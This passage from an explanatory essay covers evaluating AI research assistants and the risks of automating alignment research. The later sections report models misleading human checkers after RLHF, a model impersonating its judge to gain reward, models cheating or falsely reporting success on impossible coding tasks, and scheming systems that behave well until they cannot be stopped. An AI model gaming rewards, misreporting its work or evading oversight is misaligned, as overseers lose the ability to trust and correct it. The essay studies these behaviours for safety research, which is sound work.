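- Don't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.
- Write down a specific prediction that could turn out false, register it publicly, and run the experiment.

One reader recognised their own project in the guide's warning signs and felt crushed, but half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply because the AI had only helped organise their reasoning. The experts they contacted didn't reply. We can't tell whether the project was any good, and apparently the reader couldn't either.

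Another reader objected that scientists often do good work without a hypothesis or an experiment. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that everyone who had been fooled would claim their work was an exception. Conceptual questions are a real exception, and for these a researcher could instead write down some disputed cases before talking to the assistant, then check whether the new theory decides any of them. One could test whether a formalization is empty in much the same way. Showing the work to a fresh model is still worthwhile, but one favourable answer is weak evidence because models' verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt.

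Explanations that present both sides also seem to help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's solutions were correct. Those who knew something about a problem but weren't confident of solving it did best, and were least likely to trust a wrong answer, when the explanation listed the solution's merits and faults.

### What existing evaluations would miss

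To study assistants in real research, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) propose *field-style experiments* in *EAIRA*. Evaluators record conversations between scientists and a model and look for signs of trouble, such as a scientist rephrasing a question or giving up. In November 2024, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US brought their own problems to a session with OpenAI's o1-preview that produced 180 conversations. Afterwards, 59% reported a noticeable or significant improvement in productivity, and 21% thought the model's solutions were notably novel or groundbreaking. An LLM judge also scored 125 of the conversations on 29 scientific criteria, but Cappello and colleagues warn that people still need to validate those scores.

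On a conceptual question, signs of trouble such as repeated rephrasing could be misleading. A researcher who rephrases a question four times may be working out what they meant to ask, which could be the most useful part of the conversation. Another who gets the formula *U* = *aC* + *bI* + *cT* and leaves satisfied shows no sign of trouble, but may not understand the problem any better.

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness. These studies compare a group working with an LLM to a group that has only the internet. Because they are slow and expensive, the UK AI Security Institute also uses long-form tasks, which test the model without a user. The institute asks a model for detailed instructions, for example to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide, and has an LLM score them from 0 to 10 against an expert's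 rubric. When human experts rechecked some of the answers that the LLM grader had called feasible, they downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the grader had been too lenient about one requirement.

Pencharz and colleagues note that a valid approach gets a low score if the rubric doesn't include it. Answer keys for conceptual questions have the same weakness. Even a high score would show only that the instructions were good, not that anyone had learned from them.

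Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) came closest to the subject in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, for which they interviewed 21 philosophers at American universities. None was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They called the models "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that the models were easy to talk into contradictions and never asked questions. Some wanted a model that would attack their ideas.

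These complaints are about models from 2024 and may no longer apply. The method also relies on self-report, and a philosopher could be wrong about what helped. They might have dismissed a boring answer that contained the right distinction, or credited a lively argument that led nowhere. But the interviews suggest a good way to test understanding. Several of the philosophers said they depended on conversations with colleagues, partly because colleagues make them justify ideas they had taken for granted.

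### An illustrative trial

An uplift study could combine such conversations with cases that the researcher hasn't seen. The design below is an illustration, not an established protocol.

Suppose 36 researchers who study voting work on three confused questions: whether Alice's approval ballot is honest, whether a randomly chosen parliament represents the people, and whether someone who votes as their party recommends, without reading about the candidates, has made a choice of their own. A pilot study would check that the three questions are about equally hard for people working without help.

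Each researcher spends two hours on each question, using the assistant for one, only a library and a search engine for another, and a sham assistant for a third. The sham is a language model told to be friendly and articulate, to restate the researcher's view in technical terms and to add the occasional formula, but never to draw a distinction or raise an objection. The evaluators randomise the order of the conditions and the question assigned to each.

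Evaluators include the sham assistant because talking to anything may help. A researcher may notice a mistake just by typing out the problem, without any reply. If the real assistant does better than the search engine but no better than the sham, its ideas probably weren't what helped. The evaluators also need the condition without a chatbot, since the real assistant could beat the sham only because the sham did harm.

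A week later, each researcher states their view on each question without an assistant and applies it to ten unseen cases. One case might be two voters in different districts who agree to vote for each other's favourite candidates. There may be no correct verdict on whether this is honest, but graders can check whether the researcher's verdict follows from their own definition, and whether they notice when the verdict depends on an ambiguity.

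A researcher could do well on this by adopting a silly definition, such as "a vote is honest if the voter meant to cast it." The evaluators should therefore include a few cases that people with opposing views agree on. Most people would say that someone who takes a bribe to support a candidate they despise is not voting honestly, but the silly definition implies that they are.

The researcher then explains the issue to a colleague, who can ask questions before trying some new cases alone. If colleagues do better after hearing from researchers who had the assistant, those researchers have passed on something useful. Graders score the colleagues' answers and the transcripts without knowing which researchers had the assistant. An editor would first have to remove references to the assistant, and perhaps jargon it often uses, which could reveal the condition or impress the graders.

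The evaluators would also ask the researchers to rate their own understanding. Suppose the average self-rating is 50 out of 100 with the search engine, 70 with the sham and 72 with the assistant, while the graded scores are 52, 50 and 53. The assistant would then have made the researchers feel much better informed without noticeably improving their understanding.

The number of people required depends on *d*, the difference between two conditions' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If separate groups work under each condition, the usual approximation is

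people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). In a *crossover*, where the same people work under every condition, the evaluators compare each person with themselves. If one person's scores under two conditions correlate at *r*, the formula becomes

people in total = 2(1 − *r*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

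With *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the formulas give 63 and 32, and the standard correction for small samples raises these to 64 and 34.

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | People in a crossover (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 10 |

Three separate groups would therefore need 192 people. The crossover needs only 34, and 36 is convenient because it puts six people in each of the six possible orders. Both versions also need colleagues to listen to the explanations, though the listeners could be graduate students.

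These numbers are optimistic because they don't account for disagreement between graders. If the graders' average score has a reliability of 0.56, a difference of half a standard deviation in understanding shrinks to about 0.37 standard deviations in the scores, and each separate group needs about 114 people to detect it.

The crossover has its own weakness because people can't unlearn what they learned in an earlier session. A researcher who learns from the assistant to ask what a definition excludes will keep doing so in sessions without the assistant. That is a benefit, but it would make the assistant look less useful in the comparison. Only the first session is free of this problem, and it has just 12 people per condition.

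Recruitment may be harder still. Meyers and colleagues found 240 people online for one experiment about everyday devices, but some fields have fewer than 34 specialists worldwide, and fewer still with six free hours. Some specialists may also refuse to work without AI, as developers did in METR's research. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

Evaluators in a small field could look only for large effects, since a crossover study with ten people is enough to detect a difference of a full standard deviation. If they found no effect, the assistant might still be moderately useful. They could also recruit graduate students, but an assistant that explains well-known distinctions may help students a great deal and specialists hardly at all.

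## What if AI systems do research that people cannot reliably check?

AI agents may come to do most of the research themselves, while people only review the results. Researchers have debated this prospect most fully for alignment research, which many of them hope to automate. A mistake there could lead a company to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next generation is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing but badly wrong.

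The argument has four main premises. Safety assessments depend on judgments that people make badly. Training agents to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. AI systems may make errors that are unfamiliar to people, and many systems may make the same errors. Finally, people may not notice a mistake until the new system is in use.

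### Judging what the tests show

Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system and combine many results into a single estimate. Bowkis and colleagues consider both tasks hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

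These tasks clearly lack an agreed method, but it is less clear that people get them *systematically* wrong. The main evidence for that is historical, such as physicists' belief in the aether, and scientists who misjudge one question may judge another well. But researchers who trust their own judgment on these tasks have little track record to support it, because they haven't had the quick feedback that lets nurses learn to recognise an infection.

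The problem may grow as agents take over more of the work. At first, people choose what to measure and agents try to improve the measurement, but later agents may invent the measures too. If reviewers accept a flawed measure of honesty, the flaw affects every study that uses it. The formula *U* = *aC* + *bI* + *cT* would do little harm in a philosophy seminar, but a company that relied on a similar formula for honesty might release a dishonest system.

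### What approval selects for

Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 70 are sound, 20 have an obvious flaw, and 10 have a subtle one. Reviewers accept all the sound papers and catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones, so they also accept 2 papers with obvious flaws and 9 with subtle ones. The review is useful, because it reduces the share of flawed papers from 30% to about 14%. But the proportion of flawed papers with subtle flaws rises from a third to more than four-fifths. Training can make this worse, because the agent learns to write more of whatever reviewers accept.

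*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how accurately people could check programs written by models before and after the models were trained on human feedback. The checkers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although the models had not become better at the task. With a more accurate training signal, the models misled people far less often.

The same thing can happen with LLM judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, so the model had learned something more general than the three judges' quirks.

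In a smaller check, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before judging others accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. This is a good safeguard if the judge can solve the problem, but on a conceptual question, the judge's own answer may be no better than the one it is judging.

All these experiments used tasks with known answers because researchers couldn't have counted the errors otherwise. They are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they can't show how strong it would be in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People caught these cases, so the tests don't show that errors escape review.

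Human researchers seek approval too, and some learn to write papers that reviewers like. Models differ in degree, because developers can give a model far more feedback than any person gets in a career.

### Errors that models share

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an example of an unfamiliar mistake: an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. But an odd mistake may be easier to notice than a familiar one, and once someone has noticed it, reviewers can look for it every time. This part of the argument has the least evidence.

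There is much more evidence that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

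In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Rearranging a formula that *SLMJury* (2026) applies to panels of LLM judges gives the number of independent judges that a panel of *K* is worth, if their errors correlate at *ρ*:

independent judges = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

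| Size of panel | Worth, if errors correlate at 0.2 | Worth, if errors correlate at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other studies with different questions. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation between errors depends partly on which events the researchers chose. Even so, agreement among ten agents that a safety argument works may be hardly better evidence than the opinion of one.

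### Ten studies and one assumption

Shared errors matter most when someone combines the evidence from several studies. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. The theory has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten studies mislead. Let *q* be each study's chance of misleading when the theory is true. Then

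P(all ten mislead) = 0.05 + 0.95 × *q*¹⁰

This can't fall below 5%, no matter how small *q* is or how many studies the agents add. The true risk is about half a million times the estimate that treats the studies as independent.

A statistical check might not reveal the problem. If each study still has an overall 20% chance of misleading, *q* is about 16%, and the correlation between any two studies' errors is only about 0.21, which an analyst could easily dismiss as minor.

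The 5% is the chance that the evidence is worthless, not the chance that the system is dangerous. Suppose that, before any studies, the chance that the system was scheming was one in ten, and that a safe system would pass all ten studies. After ten reassuring results, the chance of scheming would be about 1 in 90 million if the studies were independent, which a company might accept, but about 1 in 180 if they shared the assumption, which it might not.

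The best use of an eleventh study is therefore to test the theory. If an experiment would expose a false theory 80% of the time and never reject a true one, passing the test would lower the chance that the theory is false from 5% to about 1%. But this works only if somebody has noticed the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents could produce so many studies that nobody can trace what they have in common. An agent could select the few most important ones for people to examine, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's selection.

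### Finding out too late

In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that some alignment work lacks this safeguard because the only conclusive test is unsafe. Developers can test an agent's proposal for making models more capable by training one and measuring the result, but to test its proposal for controlling a superintelligent system, they would have to build that system.

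People would still discover many mistakes earlier. For instance, if a method that makes models less prone to flattery failed on the next model, users would notice. The premise is more convincing for scheming, because a scheming system has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it. The plan also requires a new assessment for every generation. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of missing a scheming system, the chance of at least one miss would be about 18%.

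The alignment researcher Abram Demski has argued that plausible but wrong AI work is dangerous even if no system is scheming. When OpenAI's o1 was new, he found that models' attempted proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that the flaws took him longer to find as the models improved. He worried that a later model would persuade a company that inadequate safety measures worked, and that the company would rely on them while building something more powerful. He would much prefer a model that admitted it didn't know.

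AI systems have now proved famous conjectures, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps, so proofs are no longer a good example of research that people cannot reliably check. A safety plan is a better example because no such checker exists for it.

One critic replied that a system that produces plausible nonsense is simply weak, so its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail too, and it shouldn't be able to cause a disaster. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether ideas improve a model and discard those that don't, but they can't check the ideas' long-term effects as quickly. That answers the objection if progress in AI mostly depends on quick tests. The critic also pointed out that people can talk themselves into a bad safety plan without AI's help. This is true, but persuasive AI work would make it easier.

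### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He proposes that AI agents begin with the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods such as proof. People would then use a huge amount of this automated work to improve how they evaluate the rest, including the more philosophical parts. For example, agents could run experiments on when debates between AI systems help a judge, or look for signs inside a model that it is deceiving its users.

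The agents would only need to be as good as top human experts, who already evaluate each other's work. Carlsmith points out that this evaluation is easier because people usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good research. An employer's checks may catch an employee's honest bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so they may be enough if the employer knows that the employee is honest. Evidence about what an AI system is trying to do could help in the same way. It would help less with the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues, because an agent can sincerely try to do good research and still have learned bad habits from its reviewers.

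A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay called his division between kinds of research a distraction, arguing that all that matters is how easy the work is to verify. The reader said that bad scientific ideas get abandoned because people with good judgment can keep gathering evidence until everyone else has to agree, while bad philosophical ideas can last forever. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he defended the division because experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make work easy to verify.

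They mostly agree, but the reader's version is a better guide to which work to automate first. An experiment can be easy to repeat even when its most important claim, for example that it measures honesty, is hard to verify. If the first stage includes many experiments like that, it already has the verification problem it was supposed to help solve.

Another reader described asking an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea. The reader can usually check an idea the system names, but has nothing to check if it answers that the paper looks good. Carlsmith replied that developers face much the same difficulty when they ask AI systems for better model designs. That seems right if a few good suggestions are enough. But a developer who misses nine good designs can still use the tenth, while a safety assessment that misses one serious flaw may be worthless.

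### From easier tasks to harder ones

One proposed remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or *generalises*, to tasks that they can't. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would then design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict something else. Developers would also struggle to confirm that the skill had carried over, because people can't reliably check the model's work on the new task.

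Carlsmith suggests an indirect check for cases where people can grade problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on the third.

How much evidence checkable tasks provide about research that people cannot check depends on how models generalise, and the results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy problems gave limited help with hard ones, and less as the gap in difficulty grew. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most methods that trained only on easy cases did improve results on harder cases of the same form, but that the benefit was close to zero or even negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form.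 The poor transfer between forms is more worrying, because conceptual research usually differs from checkable tasks in form as well as difficulty.

Researchers could test this remedy on tasks that experts can grade but novices can't. They could train a model to judge objections, which is most of what the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures, and then have philosophers check whether it also got better at judging definitions.

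### Debate

The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In the best-known version, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. A judge who can't review a whole program may still be able to settle a dispute about one line of it.

Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. This should help expose a lying debater, but it could make a sincere mistake harder to expose, because the mistaken debater believes what it is arguing.

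*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could correct people's beliefs about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing, while a single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer made no significant difference. With LLM judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall.

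Debaters can also win by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right. The experiment used only debates in which the rhetoric also swayed at least one LLM, so the effect might be smaller in the average debate. But training debaters would also select for whatever sways the judge.

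The most encouraging result comes from training a model against a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell while its rewards rose. The researchers then added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

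The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that this can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, and conceptual objections often need more space. They have not yet tried the method on fuzzy tasks, where they expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasion from sound reasoning.

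*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to succeed on coding and logic tasks. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so long exchanges may be unnecessary. On conceptual questions, however, it is hard to establish that the critic is better than the judge.

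### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater can also hide a mistake by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent may know that one of the answers must be wrong but not which one, so the judge sees a detailed argument with no identified flaw. Researchers call this problem *obfuscated arguments* and have seen it in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. To win, the prover must pick a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither system can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show that they are wrong.

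These rules can also defeat some good arguments. Suppose an argument consists of 100 true claims, and the estimator gives each a 99% probability. If the conclusion needs every claim, these small doubts could add up to complete doubt about it. If it needs only a majority, at least 50 claims would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. The expected number of false claims is 1, so the chance of 50 or more is at most 1 in 50, or 2%, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this second kind of argument *stable*, and their guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only to stable arguments. Their first definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of them found and corrected.

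Bowkis and colleagues, Irving among them, doubt that existing forms of debate can handle safety assessments. People would still have to judge some of the smaller claims, such as how relevant an experiment is, and someone would have to combine uncertain claims whose errors are related. Conceptual arguments are harder still because they often need all their premises, so a long one could lose even if it were sound. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion would withstand more doubt, but if they all relied on one premise, they could make the conclusion no more certain than that premise.
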